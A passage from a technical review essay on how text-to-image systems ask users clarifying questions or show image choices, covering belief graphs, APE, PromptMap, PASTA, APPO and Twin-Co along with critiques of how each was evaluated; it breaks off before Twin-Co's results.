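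An attribute also matters less if its entity may not be in the image. If the system asked what the fork was made of, the answer would be useless in the 65 percent of cases without a fork. The system could allow for this by multiplying an attribute's score by the probability that its entity is present, which would cut the score of any question about the fork's attributes to about a third.

The system now asks what kind of breakfast the family is having and offers the most likely cuisines as answers. The user says it is Japanese. A language model adds this to the prompt, which becomes "A family having a Japanese breakfast", and the system rebuilds the belief graph from the new prompt. The cuisine is now certain, so its entropy is 0 and the system doesn't need to ask about it again. Rice and chopsticks should become more likely, and the fork less likely. The system can then ask its next question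 or draw the picture.

A score for single items leaves out how an answer changes the probabilities of other items, such as the fork. Knowing the cuisine also helps the system predict the food, the cutlery and possibly the table, while knowing the wood would help it predict almost nothing else. Asking about the cuisine is therefore even more useful than its score suggests. A full calculation would add up the expected effect of each answer on the whole graph, which is much more work.

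### Three ways to choose a question

Hahn and colleagues tested three agents that differ in how they choose what to ask:

- Ag1 calculates a score for the items in the belief graph and asks about the item with the highest score.
- Ag2 gives the belief graph to a language model and lets the model write the question.
- Ag3 does not use the graph to choose its questions. A language model writes them from the conversation so far, following a set of principles.

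The principles are much the same as those a good illustrator would follow with a client. A question should be relevant to the prompt and easy to answer, and the answer should reduce the system's uncertainty about the picture, including its layout and style. The system should also avoid asking for anything it already knows. For example, it shouldn't ask "Is the food Japanese or American?" after the user has requested a Japanese breakfast. A request such as "Describe the mood of the scene in detail" may reduce uncertainty, but it takes a lot of effort to answer.

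All three agents rely on instructions to a language model and hand-written rules. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that none of them was trained to ask questions that lead to better results. They trained their own questioner with that aim.

*T2I-Copilot* also works without training. Its first component, the Input Interpreter, reads the prompt and any reference pictures, then lists each ambiguous element, why it is ambiguous and a question that would settle it. The user can answer, or the language model can fill in an answer itself, so a user who doesn't want to answer still gets a picture. Another component checks the finished picture and suggests changes if it falls short.

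### Results with a simulated user

In the automatic tests, each agent started with a short caption and questioned a simulated user for up to 15 turns. Hahn and colleagues used images from COCO, ImageInWords and their own collection, DesignBench. ImageInWords has very detailed descriptions, so there is more for an agent to find out.

DesignBench exists because people often use image generators for artistic and design work, which everyday photographs represent poorly. It includes cartoons, artistic photographs and realistic-looking but improbable scenes. In a cartoon or a poster, the style may matter as much as the objects, so an agent that asks only what is in the scene will miss much of the user's intent.

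Hahn and colleagues report that their agents at least doubled the VQAScore of a picture drawn directly from the short caption. On COCO, the direct picture scored 0.30, so the agents reached about 0.6 or more. On ImageInWords, the best agent improved the score by a factor of about 1.8, slightly less than the reported doubling. That gain is still large, and it may be smaller than on COCO because the ImageInWords descriptions contain more detail than 15 questions can recover.

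Ag3, the only one of the three agents that does not use the belief graph to decide what to ask, performed best. The result supports asking questions, but it gives no evidence that the graph's probabilities and importance scores help to choose them. One possible reason is that Ag1 has to ask about one item at a time, while a language model can ask a broader question, such as what the kitchen looks like. A simulated user can answer that in full without effort, and the answer might settle five attributes at once.

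Showing the graph to users could still be useful, whichever method writes the questions, because a user who sees "white, 61 percent" beside the rabbit learns what the system is about to assume. The scores for the finished pictures cannot measure this benefit, because the simulated user answers questions and does not edit the graph. In a survey by Hahn and colleagues, most people said they found the questions and the graph helpful.

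### What human raters preferred

Raters also ranked four pictures by how closely they matched each reference image: one drawn directly from the short caption and one from each of the three agents. Hahn and colleagues report 550 prompt-image pairs, but their breakdown of two groups of 250 and one of 21 adds up to 521.

In a little over 80 percent of cases, the raters preferred a picture by one of the agents to the direct picture. This is not far above the 75 percent expected if the raters had chosen at random, since agents made three of the four pictures.

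A fairer test of asking would compare the direct picture with the picture from one agent, so that each would win 50 percent of the time by chance. The order of the four systems is more informative than the combined figure. The raters and VQAScore agreed on that order for COCO and DesignBench, but their agreement does not show that people saw a twofold improvement.

### Objections to the method

The belief graph describes what a language model expects, and a different model draws the picture. The two may disagree badly. Suppose the graph is right that only 9 percent of users want an American breakfast, but the generator draws one 90 percent of the time. If it divides the other 10 percent equally among the seven remaining cuisines, the chance that a picture matches what the user wants is

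$$0.09 \times 0.90 + 7 \times 0.13 \times \frac{0.10}{7} \approx 0.09.$$

A question about the cuisine is very valuable here. Suppose instead that 90 percent of users want an American breakfast as well. The chance of a match rises to about 81 percent, and the same question is mostly a waste of time. The system needs to know both what users want and what the generator does by default to tell which situation it is in.

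Hahn and colleagues present the graph as uncertainty about the user's intent, so it doesn't have to match what the generator tends to draw. That is fair, but it is still unclear how well the probabilities estimate intent, since a language model's figure of "9 percent" is not based on a survey of people who ask for breakfast scenes. *ProactGen* suggests a way to include the system's defaults. In its examples, the useful questions concerned details that were already set in a draft without the user choosing them, such as where the camera was and which way a man faced.

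Importance has a similar problem. The graph gives each item one score based on the prompt, but people who type the same words may care about different things. For a furniture catalogue, the wood might have an importance of 0.9 and the cuisine 0.1. The scores in the breakfast example should then swap, to 2.70 for the wood and 0.30 for the cuisine, but the system would still ask about the cuisine first. The user can correct this by opening the graph and choosing oak, but only if they notice the table among the other items. A system could also begin by asking what the picture is for, which adds one question but could improve the order of the others.

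The simulated user's patience probably makes the agents look better than they would with real people, since a dull question only uses up a turn. Later systems partly address this. Pranav M R and colleagues describe A-MPQC, which helps people generate designs and adapts as they answer or reject its questions. It can switch between open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which take different amounts of effort to answer. If broad questions explain Ag3's lead over Ag1, some of that lead might disappear with people who give short answers.

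Even a willing user may not have an answer. The simulated user in *ProactGen* sometimes returned "unknown". In other cases it answered correctly, but the generator did not follow the improved prompt. Asking questions cannot fix this second problem, which limits what any agent that asks them can achieve with a given generator.

The comparison with a single direct picture also favors the agents. They received up to 15 answers about the reference image, while the direct method received only the short caption, so it would be surprising if the extra information had not helped. Users do not normally stop at the first picture. They look at it, notice that the breakfast is American and add "Japanese" to the prompt. Fifteen rounds of such corrections would also give the generator a lot of new information, and the user would choose what to correct after seeing what was wrong.

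The experiment shows that a language model can find useful missing details by asking questions, and that the picture reflects the answers once they are added to the prompt. Both were uncertain after TIED, because its clarifications sometimes made pictures worse. The three agents had the same number of turns, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing them with the direct picture. To show that questions work better than ordinary revision, an experiment would have to give both methods the same amount of the user's time.

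## The case for showing pictures to choose from

People recognise what they want more easily than they describe it. Someone who wants a picture of a family at breakfast may have no answer to "What kind of lighting would you like?" but still be able to pick the right one from four pictures of kitchens. On this view, a clarifying question should be a visual query, meaning that its answers are pictures.

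Search engines face a similar problem. *Asking Multimodal Clarifying Questions in Mixed-Initiative Conversational Search* (2024) introduces Melon, a collection of more than 4,000 clarifying questions with more than 14,000 images. The images are meant to reassure users that the system has understood them and to give them something to discuss, such as one part of a bicycle.

Unlike a search engine, which can fetch existing pictures, an image generator has to draw the ones it offers. This takes longer, but it shows the user what the generator does with a word. If the user picks "rustic" from a list of words, the generator may draw a kitchen that the user would never call rustic. With a visual query, the user sees that kitchen before choosing.

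Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, base their case on two problems. The user doesn't know how the generator will interpret a prompt, and the system lacks information about what the user wants. Their system, Adaptive Prompt Elicitation (APE), uses visual queries to address both.

### How APE works

In their example, a hiker called Sarah types "an app icon for hiking". APE asks what the main visual element should be and shows her pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. She clicks the mountain. APE adds this to an editable list of requirements on the screen and asks its next question. If no picture suits her, she can choose "Other" and type an answer. When she is happy with the list, she clicks "Submit" and gets a finished picture. She can then answer more questions and try again.

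Wen and colleagues define the goal as finding the prompt

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[U_{\theta^*}(y)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the image generator, $y$ is a picture it might draw from the prompt $x$, and $U_{\theta^*}(y)$ measures how well the picture fits the user's intent $\theta^*$. We take an expectation because one prompt can yield many pictures. The system cannot solve this directly because it doesn't know $\theta^*$.

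APE describes the intent as a set of features with values, such as (style, watercolour) or (lighting, golden hour). After $t$ answers, it knows only some of them:

$$R_t = \{(v_i, s_i)\}, \qquad R_{t+1} = R_t \cup \{(v_{q_t}, a_t)\}.$$

Each $v_i$ is a feature and $s_i$ is its value. The first set, $R_0$, holds whatever the user's prompt already states. When the user answers a question about the feature $v_{q_t}$, APE adds that feature to the set with the chosen value $a_t$.

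In each round, a language model takes $R_t$ and generates features that would help to clarify it, instead of choosing from a fixed list. For a portrait, these might include facial expression and gaze direction, which would not make sense for a landscape.

The language model also imagines complete intents that fit the answers so far. Each of these samples fills in every open feature, as if a particular user had described the whole picture. The share of samples with a given value serves as the probability of that value. APE then scores each possible question $q$ by its "expected alignment utility gain",

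$$\text{EAUG}(q) = \alpha_q H_q, \qquad H_q = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i,$$

and asks the one with the highest score. Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th of the $m$ options, given the answers so far. As with the belief graph, the score is the importance of the feature, $\alpha_q$, times the entropy of the answer, $H_q$. The difference is that the probabilities come from counting values across whole imagined pictures.

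Once APE has chosen a question, it writes a prompt for each option and generates the pictures. The pictures share the same starting noise and settings so that, as far as possible, only the feature in question differs between them. Each picture also has a text label.

At the end, a language model writes guidelines for prompting the particular image generator, then follows them to write a prompt that includes every requirement.

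### A small example

The numbers here are made up for illustration. Sarah has chosen the mountain, and the language model has imagined four equally likely icons:

| Imagined icon | Style | Time of day | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flat | Day | Rounded square |
| 2 | Flat | Day | Rounded square |
| 3 | 3D | Day | Rounded square |
| 4 | 3D | Night | Rounded square |
| **Entropy of the answer (bits)** | **1** | **0.81** | **0** |

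Style splits the icons two and two, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Time of day splits them three and one, which gives

$$-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 \tfrac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

If both features matter equally, APE asks about the style, since all four icons have the same outline.

These entropies are also the expected information gain, the amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty about the whole icon on average. Four equally likely icons carry 2 bits of uncertainty. An answer about style always leaves two icons, or 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit. An answer about the time of day leaves three icons with probability $\tfrac{3}{4}$ and one icon with probability $\tfrac{1}{4}$. The remaining uncertainty averages $\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3 \approx 1.19$ bits, so the gain is about 0.81 bits.

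This only works if the user's intent determines the answer. If Sarah likes both styles and clicks one at random, the answer contains less information about what she wants than the score predicts. Wen and colleagues explicitly assume that the user's answers are reliable enough.

Suppose she picks 3D. That leaves only icons 3 and 4, so APE has the language model describe new icons that all have a mountain and a 3D style. These may introduce new features, such as the material of the mountain.

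The method depends on the samples being varied enough. With four independent samples, a value that one user in ten wants would be missing about two thirds of the time ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). Like the belief-graph score, APE's score does not account for whether an answer would help settle other features. APE picks up such connections only when it draws new samples, after the user has answered.

### Tests with simulated users

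Wen and colleagues tested APE on 30 cases from DesignBench and 29 from IDEA-Bench, a benchmark of professional design work. *IDEA-Bench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has 275 cases across 100 tasks, collected from designers and design websites. Eleven of the tasks involve generating a single picture from text alone, such as a poster, a logo or a business card. Liang and colleagues argue that typical users write a brief description and accept what the generator adds, while professionals control every visual detail. The benchmark's prompts are so detailed that they average more than ten times the length of those in the older benchmarks they compare. Each case has six yes-or-no grading questions, ranging from basic requirements to fine detail and aesthetic quality. The best generator in their results, FLUX.1, scored only 46 out of 100 on the text-to-image tasks, even with a language model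 rephrasing the prompts.

For APE, Wen and colleagues used the short description of each task as the opening prompt and the long prompt as the user's hidden intent. FLUX.1 generated five reference images from each long prompt. They measured how similar the results were to the reference images and descriptions, rather than using the six grading questions.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. On DesignBench it received the target picture, like a person who knows what they want but hasn't described it. On IDEA-Bench it received the long prompt, like a client with a written brief. It answered up to 15 questions with at most five options each, and FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of the same generator, generated the images. Each case was run five times.

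The table compares APE with three other methods. One used the opening prompt unchanged, one had a language model rewrite it without asking anything, and one had a language model choose the questions without the formula. DreamSim is a similarity measure trained on human judgements.

| Benchmark and measure | Opening prompt | Rewritten prompt | Questions without the formula | APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
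| IDEA-Bench, DINOv2 | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.596 | 0.613 |
| IDEA-Bench, DreamSim | 0.554 | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.621 |
| IDEA-Bench, VQAScore | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.674 | 0.678 |
| DesignBench, DINOv2 | 0.664 | 0.668 | 0.676 | 0.679 |
| DesignBench, DreamSim | 0.639 | 0.633 | 0.636 | 0.654 |
| DesignBench, VQAScore | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.901 | 0.904 |

APE has the highest score in every row. Wen and colleagues also ran four tests comparing the text of the prompts with the full descriptions, and APE came first in two. APE needed fewer questions than the version without the formula to reach a given level, and its advantage was clearest in the first few rounds and on IDEA-Bench.

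Most of the benefit comes from asking at all. On IDEA-Bench, APE raised DINOv2 similarity by 0.142 over the opening prompt, and the version without the formula raised it by 0.125. The difference is 0.017, while the 95 percent confidence interval extends 0.14 either side of each version's score. In Hahn and colleagues' tests, the agent that let a language model write questions freely did better than the one that scored items in the belief graph. The two papers don't settle whether a formula chooses better questions than an unaided language model.

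The results for individual types of design are more uneven. For interior design, DINOv2 similarity rose 85 percent, from 0.362 to 0.671, but rewriting the prompt without asking anything reached 0.619, so the questions account for only a small part of the gain. For business cards, the version without the formula scored 0.577 and APE scored 0.499. For tickets, APE scored slightly lower than the opening prompt on DINOv2 and higher on DreamSim. The generator was bad at writing legible text, and Wen and colleagues warn that similarity scores are a poor guide to quality there. The 29 cases were spread over nine types of design, so each figure is based on about three cases.

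The gains were much larger on IDEA-Bench than on DesignBench, and Wen and colleagues suggest this is because APE helps more with complex tasks. There are at least two other possible reasons. The opening prompts on DesignBench already produced pictures with a VQAScore of 0.891, which left little to ask about. And the reference images on IDEA-Bench came from FLUX.1 itself, so a prompt existed that would lead the same family of generators close to the target, while there may be no such prompt for the picture a real user has in mind.

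The experiment also has no method that offers the same questions and options in words only, so the results cannot show whether the pictures helped. A simulated user would be a poor test of this anyway, because the claim is that people find it easier to recognise a picture than to describe one. A language model with a written brief doesn't have that difficulty and could choose from the labels alone. In a study with 128 human participants, those who used APE rated their results as closer to what they wanted than those who wrote their own prompts did. But the study compared APE as a whole with manual prompting, so it doesn't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the questions either.

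### Letting users look around

A system can also show pictures without estimating what the user wants. *PromptMap* (Adamkiewicz, Romanowski and colleagues, 2025) arranges about 12 million example prompts on a map that users can drag and zoom. Pictures with similar subjects lie close together, so robots form one region and garden parties another. Users can point at an example to see its picture and prompt, with notes on qualities like lighting and mood, and can copy the prompt and change it.

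A language model wrote the prompts in stages, expanding 160 general categories into subcategories, ideas, locations and subjects. The researchers used stages because the model kept repeating the same subjects when they simply asked it for prompts. A fast version of Stable Diffusion XL drew one picture for each prompt.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues asked 60 people to make a desktop wallpaper and a birthday card. Twenty used PromptMap, 20 could search a collection of prompts written by other users, and 20 had no examples. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of workload, usability, support for creativity or satisfaction with the pictures. With 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. On average, people took 408 seconds per task without examples, 549 with the search and 623 with PromptMap, though times varied a lot within each group.

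Interviews with 12 other people, mostly researchers and engineers, were more favourable. Without examples, they changed a word or two and looked at the result. With examples, they looked for a picture close to what they wanted and started from its prompt. One said the notes reminded them that a prompt can mention things like cool colours, which they had forgotten to type. Several found the map awkward because they had to select a point to see its picture and had trouble doing so. They would have preferred a grid.

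Participants also suggested an assistant or a questionnaire to guide them through the scene, style and colours, which is close to what APE does. With a map of 12 million examples, users have to find the relevant choices themselves. APE finds choices for them, but it shows only a handful.

*A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026) compares 51 other visual interfaces for steering image generators, including systems where the user moves a slider, drags part of the picture, paints over an area or supplies a reference image. Unlike a short list, a slider lets the user stop at any point between two options, but it can be hard to control because equal movements don't always produce equally visible changes. In most of the 51 systems, a given control always triggers the same operation in the generator. APE adapts more, since each answer affects the next question.

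### Details that come with the picture

Unlike a question in words, which can be about one thing only, a picture always shows other things too. Sarah may be choosing between a day icon and a night icon when the night icon happens to include a tent. If she clicks it because of the tent, APE records only "time of day: night", and the next picture may leave the tent out. She might also reject the night icon because she dislikes the tent.

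Using the same starting noise for every option reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because the options have different prompts and changing one word can alter parts of the picture unrelated to that word. Labels help by showing users which difference to look at.

Generators sometimes keep adding such extras even when users ask them not to. One participant in the 128-person study, who was writing prompts by hand, wanted a blue sports car and kept getting orange stripes. The stripes remained after ten attempts and an explicit request for no stripes of other colours. A minority of APE's users also reported that colours or small elements were inconsistent, or that a picture got worse as they refined it. Wen and colleagues attribute these problems to the image generator, which is plausible, but a system that asks its questions through pictures depends on that generator at every step.

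The extra details can also reveal problems that a list of words would not. If all the mountain icons have snow on them and Sarah wants a summer scene, she can add "no snow" to her requirements.

### The price of each question

APE has to draw its options before the user can answer. In the 128-person study, the 64 people who used it answered 676 visual queries, or about 10.6 each. They requested an average of 4.9 finished pictures, compared with 8.1 for the people who wrote their own prompts. If each query had up to five options, as in the simulated tests, APE drew as many as 53 option pictures per person to save about three finished ones.

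This may not matter much with a fast generator, although one participant said the system could be faster. Wen and colleagues estimate that if a generator needs 30 to 60 seconds per picture, making five finished pictures instead of eight would save 1.5 to 3 minutes. Their estimate leaves out the time needed to draw the options. Even if the generator drew all the options for a question at the same time, 10.6 questions would add 5 to 11 minutes of waiting.

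Their solution is to draw the options with a fast generator and the final picture with a slower, better one. This would cut the wait, but it weakens one of the main reasons for using pictures. The user would see how the fast generator draws "rustic", and the slower one might draw it differently.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues avoid the wait by generating the pictures in advance, which takes about 600 gigabytes of storage. But a stored collection can't show Sarah her own icon in two styles. Its examples also differ from one another in many ways at once, which makes the problem of unrelated details worse.

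### What a short list leaves out

A list of options may also influence the answer. If APE shows four styles of kitchen, a user who had something else in mind may settle for the closest, or forget the original idea. The options are a language model's guesses about what people want, so unusual wishes are the most likely to be missing.

Participants rarely used the "Other" button, which let them type their own answer. It accounted for 31 of the 676 answers, or 4.6 percent, and 46 of the 64 participants never used it. Wen and colleagues suggest that the options may have covered what most people wanted, or that typing may have been more trouble than clicking a picture. A few participants did say that the options constrained them.

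One participant's bedroom prompt shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. It began as 21 words asking for a fireplace, a four-poster bed and big windows. It ended as 160 words that included pastel murals, pop art and strips of light under the furniture. Wen and colleagues see this as someone discovering their preferences by comparing pictures, but the same thing would happen if someone picked the best of whatever the system offered. Asking two groups the same question with different options could help separate the explanations. If many people choose a pastel mural when they see one, but hardly anyone types it in otherwise, the options are shaping the answers.

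The simulated tests can't detect this effect because the simulated user's target never changes. Multiple-choice questions in words also narrow the choice, so the effect isn't limited to pictures. Open questions avoid it, but users then have the difficulty of describing what they want. PromptMap's users had a much wider choice, and some said it gave them ideas beyond their original ones.

Some useful questions can't be answered by choosing from pictures, such as what the image is for, what name goes on a business card, or what date goes on a ticket. APE's users can type such details into the list of requirements. They added or changed an entry there 156 times, which was 13 percent of all their actions.

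## The case for learning from choices over several turns

Wen and colleagues' visual queries vary one feature at a time, so their system has to choose which feature to ask about. A system can also draw complete pictures straight away and learn from the user's reactions. Someone who typed "a family having breakfast" might see a watercolour of pancakes, a photograph of porridge on a balcony and two ordinary kitchens, and pick the balcony photograph. That choice may reveal something about the food, the setting and the style, including details nobody would have thought to ask about.

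*Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) argues that choosing between images over several turns suits people better than explaining what they want. People compare pictures more reliably than they score them, and if they knew which words would produce the right mood or style, they would have put those words in the prompt.

It is hard to tell why the user picked the picture of the balcony. They may have liked the porridge, the morning light or the photographic style. Three recent systems handle this differently. PASTA learns a model of people's tastes, APPO compares the prompts behind the chosen and rejected pictures, and Twin-Co describes its own picture in words and asks the user about it.

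### A session with PASTA

Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, built PASTA at Google. A session lasts five turns, and each turn has four steps:

1. A language model that can also read images (Gemini 1.5 Flash) reads the first prompt and the user's choices so far. It writes 25 new versions of the prompt, five in each of five categories.
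2. A smaller language model scores the 25 versions, and PASTA keeps the best four, with no more than one from any category.
3. The image generator draws four pictures from each version. The user sees all 16 in four columns, without the prompts. This set of candidates is called a slate.
4. The user picks the column they like best.

For example, for the prompt "A train is going down the train tracks", the categories included lighting, type of train and setting, with versions such as a train at sunset, a double-decker train and a train in a snowy landscape.

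### Choice models and utility models

To train the system, Nabati and colleagues needed to predict how people would react to a slate. They used two linked models. A utility model estimates how satisfied a user would be with a column, and a choice model turns those estimates into the probability that the user picks each one:

$$P(\text{column } \ell \mid k) = \frac{\exp(\tau R_\ell^k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \exp(\tau R_j^k)}.$$

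Here $k$ is the type of user, $R_\ell^k$ is the utility of column $\ell$ for that type, and $\tau$ controls how consistently people pick the column with the highest utility. At $\tau = 0$ they pick at random. The formula assumes that people choose what they like, but Nabati and colleagues acknowledge that other things, such as a column's position on the screen, may also influence the choice.

Nobody labels the types in advance. The training alternates between estimating which type each person probably belongs to and adjusting each type's tastes to fit the choices of the people assigned to it. Suppose half of all users favour watercolours and half favour photographs. Watercolour fans pick a watercolour column 60 percent of the time, and photograph fans pick it 20 percent of the time. (These figures are made up.) After one watercolour pick, the probability that the user is a watercolour fan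 is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75,$$

and after a second it is 0.9.

Nabati and colleagues trained the models first on large public collections of single choices and ratings, then on sessions they recorded themselves. Accuracy improved as they added user types and levelled off at around 16. On the recorded sessions, the model predicted about 70 percent of choices correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four columns. Some user types had recognisable favourites, such as pictures of animals or food.

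### Training for the last picture

PASTA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions lead to good results later. The aim is to find a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing slates, that maximises

$$v^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the user's satisfaction at turn $t$ and $H$ is the number of turns, here five. The average runs over types of user and first prompts. In the main experiments, only the last turn earned a reward. A first slate of four attractive kitchens might please the user more than one that mixes kitchens, balconies and styles, but the mixed slate can be worth more if the choice leads to a better fifth picture.

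Comparing every possible slate would be slow, since there are 12,650 ways to choose four prompts from 25. PASTA therefore gives each prompt $p$ a value $f(h, p)$, given the history $h$ of the session, and treats the value of a slate $P$ as the average over its four prompts:

$$q(h, P) = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{p \in P} f(h, p).$$

It then calculates only 25 numbers. The average ignores overlap, so four nearly identical prompts could score as highly as four varied ones. Requiring one prompt per category makes up for this.

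The training data consists of finished sessions, so the program cannot try a new slate and see what happens. Nabati and colleagues use a method called implicit Q-learning, which minimises

$$\left(q(h_t, P_t) - r_t - v(h_{t+1})\right)^2 + \left|\alpha - \mathbb{1}[x<0]\right| x^2, \qquad x = \hat{q}(h_t, P_t) - v(h_t).$$

The first term fits the value of a slate to its immediate reward plus the value $v$ of the position it leads to. The second fits $v$ to $\hat{q}$, a slightly older copy of the slate values. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the second term penalizes a $v$ that is too low more than one that is too high. If the recorded slates at some point had values of 0.4 and 0.8 equally often, $v$ would be 0.68 rather than the plain average of 0.6. This asymmetry moves $v$ towards the values of the better slates in the data without requiring estimates for slates that no user ever saw.

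### The sessions and the results

About 100 paid raters produced more than 7,000 sessions with slates chosen at random. Each session began with a prompt of at most 12 words. The raters judged a column by its best picture and could add a comment of up to 12 words. About 20 percent of the data includes comments. Raters were told not to use comments to change their original goal, so the data provides little evidence about people who change their minds. The choice and utility models then generated more than 30,000 further five-turn sessions with simulated users.

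Nabati and colleagues trained one version of PASTA on human sessions, one on simulated sessions and one on both, and compared them with Gemini 1.5 Flash without this training. Human raters said whether each turn's pictures were better than, worse than or the same as the previous turn's. The version trained on both did best, and the version trained on human sessions alone also beat the untrained model. The version trained on simulated sessions alone did slightly worse than the untrained model.

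The versions ranked differently in tests with simulated users. With a reward only at the end, the version trained on simulated sessions scored 9.26, the mixed version 8.81 and the human-only version 8.7. This is unsurprising, because the simulated users behave exactly as the training data predicts. But anyone who relied on the simulated test would have picked the only version that real people liked less than the untrained model.

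Asking whether each turn improves on the last also favors systems with a poor first slate, because they have more room to improve. A direct comparison of the final pictures avoids this problem, and in that comparison PASTA achieved an 85 percent relative improvement over the untrained model. If this means that raters preferred PASTA's pictures 1.85 times as often, and there were no ties, the split was about 65 to 35. When the researchers replaced Stable Diffusion XL with Flux.1 without retraining PASTA, the improvement fell to 20 percent, or about 55 to 45 on the same reading. Much of what PASTA had learned may therefore have been specific to Stable Diffusion XL.

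Nabati and colleagues could not randomly assign raters to versions, so differences in timing and rater availability may have affected the turn-by-turn results. The study shows that training helps an agent choose slates, but it has no condition in which users answer questions, so it does not show that choosing pictures works better than answering questions.

### How APPO changes the prompt

APPO (Adaptive Preferential Prompt Optimization) needs no training sessions. It shows nine pictures, the user selects one or more, and a language model infers from the selection how to change the prompts. An earlier method, *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024), showed two pictures at a time and learned to predict which prompts the user would like. Li and colleagues point out that this method chose from a fixed list of prompts, so it could not write a new one for an unusual request.

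In one of their examples, the user likes a rustic, sepia crossroads and a foggy one in the style of film noir, but not a cyberpunk crossroads or a watercolour village. APPO prepares the next prompts in three ways:

- **Retain.** It keeps the two chosen prompts unchanged, so the best pictures so far stay available.
- **Align.** The language model compares the chosen prompts with the rejected ones and describes what the user seems to prefer. It then rewrites rejected prompts accordingly. The watercolour village becomes a village crossroads at golden hour, with a weathered signpost that still has its hand-painted flowers.
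- **Expand.** It combines the chosen prompts, here into a sepia crossroads in fog, and makes further changes at random.

The retained prompts go in first, and prompts from the other two methods fill the remaining places. If the user selects two of nine pictures, the next slate has two retained, three aligned and four expanded prompts.

If every prompt soon describes a sepia crossroads, the user has nothing new to choose from. APPO therefore measures the average similarity $s$ between the retained and aligned prompts and makes larger random changes when they are alike. A formula that does this is

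$$v = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}},$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest similarities so far in the session. At $v = 0$ only a few words change, and at $v = 1$ the style may change completely. The pseudocode that Li and colleagues print has $s_{\max} - s$ on top, which would do the reverse of what they describe and is probably a slip. In a last step, another call to the language model compares each new prompt with the user's first one and restores any missing objects.

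In tests with simulated users, the full method improved similarity to a hidden target by 19.64 percent over simple paraphrasing. The gain was 14.66 percent without the adjustable random changes, and under 10 percent without the align step or the expand step. The simulated users always chose the pictures closest to the target, so the test shows that the steps work together when choices are reliable.

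### APPO with sixteen people

Li and colleagues then had 16 people, aged 24 to 28, use APPO and three alternatives. One was PromptCharm, a tool for editing prompts by hand. Another used DSPy, a program that rewrites prompts from the user's written feedback. The third asked clarifying questions using Hahn and colleagues' method, so this is one of the few direct comparisons between choosing pictures and answering questions. Each person used each system twice, first to reproduce a target picture and then to make a picture of their own choice. They stopped when they were satisfied or after ten rounds.

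With APPO, participants needed fewer than four rounds on average, compared with more than six for PromptCharm. DSPy took a similar number of rounds but significantly more time, because people had to write feedback. Clarifying questions also took significantly more time, and some participants disliked how many there were. Participants rated APPO as less mentally demanding than all three alternatives and felt that the results were more worth the effort. However, they found it less expressive, since they could only select pictures.

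The reported times do not include waiting for pictures. A set of nine took about 20 seconds to generate, and a single picture took less than five. Users therefore waited as much as 80 seconds over up to four rounds of APPO, compared with roughly 30 seconds for six single pictures in PromptCharm. APPO may still have been faster overall, but by less than the reported difference.

Another weakness of the comparison with questions is that the nine pictures in the question condition came from nine paraphrases of one prompt, while APPO's nine prompts were designed to differ in style. Participants may have liked the variety as much as the freedom from questions. A system could ask two questions and then show nine varied pictures, but the study did not test this combination.

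APPO failed in two of its 32 trials, both with pictures the participants had chosen themselves. One person wanted Jörmungandr, the serpent of Norse myth, but could not remember its name and asked for "a big creature that has a long, coiled body". APPO tried several fantasy creatures but never found the right one. Li and colleagues admit that a missing main object is hard to recover from choices, because there are too many possibilities and each choice gives too little information. They assume that the first prompt names every essential object, and they instruct the language model to change the style and keep the subject, which hinders a search for a new one. A single question, such as "Is it from a myth?", might have helped more here than ten rounds of pictures did.

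The other person kept selecting pictures that each had one feature they wanted, hoping that APPO would combine those features. The pictures also had features they did not want, and APPO could not distinguish these from the wanted ones.

### Asking about the picture just drawn

Twin-Co, which Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Twin Co-Adaptive Dialogue for Progressive Image Generation*, introduced, gets around this problem by letting the user react in words. It draws a picture from the first prompt, and a language model that can read images (Qwen-VL) writes several captions, each about a different part of the picture. Twin-Co then calculates an ambiguity score,

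$$\delta = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{sim}(P, C_i),$$

where $P$ is the current prompt, $C_i$ is one of $N$ captions, and sim is the similarity of their embeddings. If $\delta$ is above a set threshold, the system writes a question about the mismatch. GPT-4 then summarises the whole conversation as a new prompt for the next picture.

Suppose the captions for the breakfast picture are "a family at a table", "a plate of pancakes" and "a sunny kitchen", with made-up similarities to the prompt of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The average is 0.7, so $\delta$ is 0.3. A useful question would be whether the family should be eating pancakes, which the generator added although the prompt didn't mention them. Unlike a belief graph built from the prompt, this approach uses what the generator produced.

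But the score rises both when the generator adds pancakes and when it leaves out something the user requested. In the second case, the user has already said what they want, so a question about it would waste their time. The score also doesn't weight details by importance, so a picture with many harmless details could look highly ambiguous.

It is unclear whether the finished system asks these questions. Wang and colleagues treat the captions and the score as part of an internal process for training the image generator. For ordinary use, they list only three steps: recording the conversation, summarising it and drawing a picture. They say they leave out the internal process to save time. A user of that version would look at the picture and write the next correction unprompted.

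### How well Twin-Co did

Wang and colleagues tested Twin-Co with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old generator, on prompts from a public dataset. The conversations were simulated and lasted at least four rounds. The similarity columns show how closely the picture matches the prompt and a reference image.

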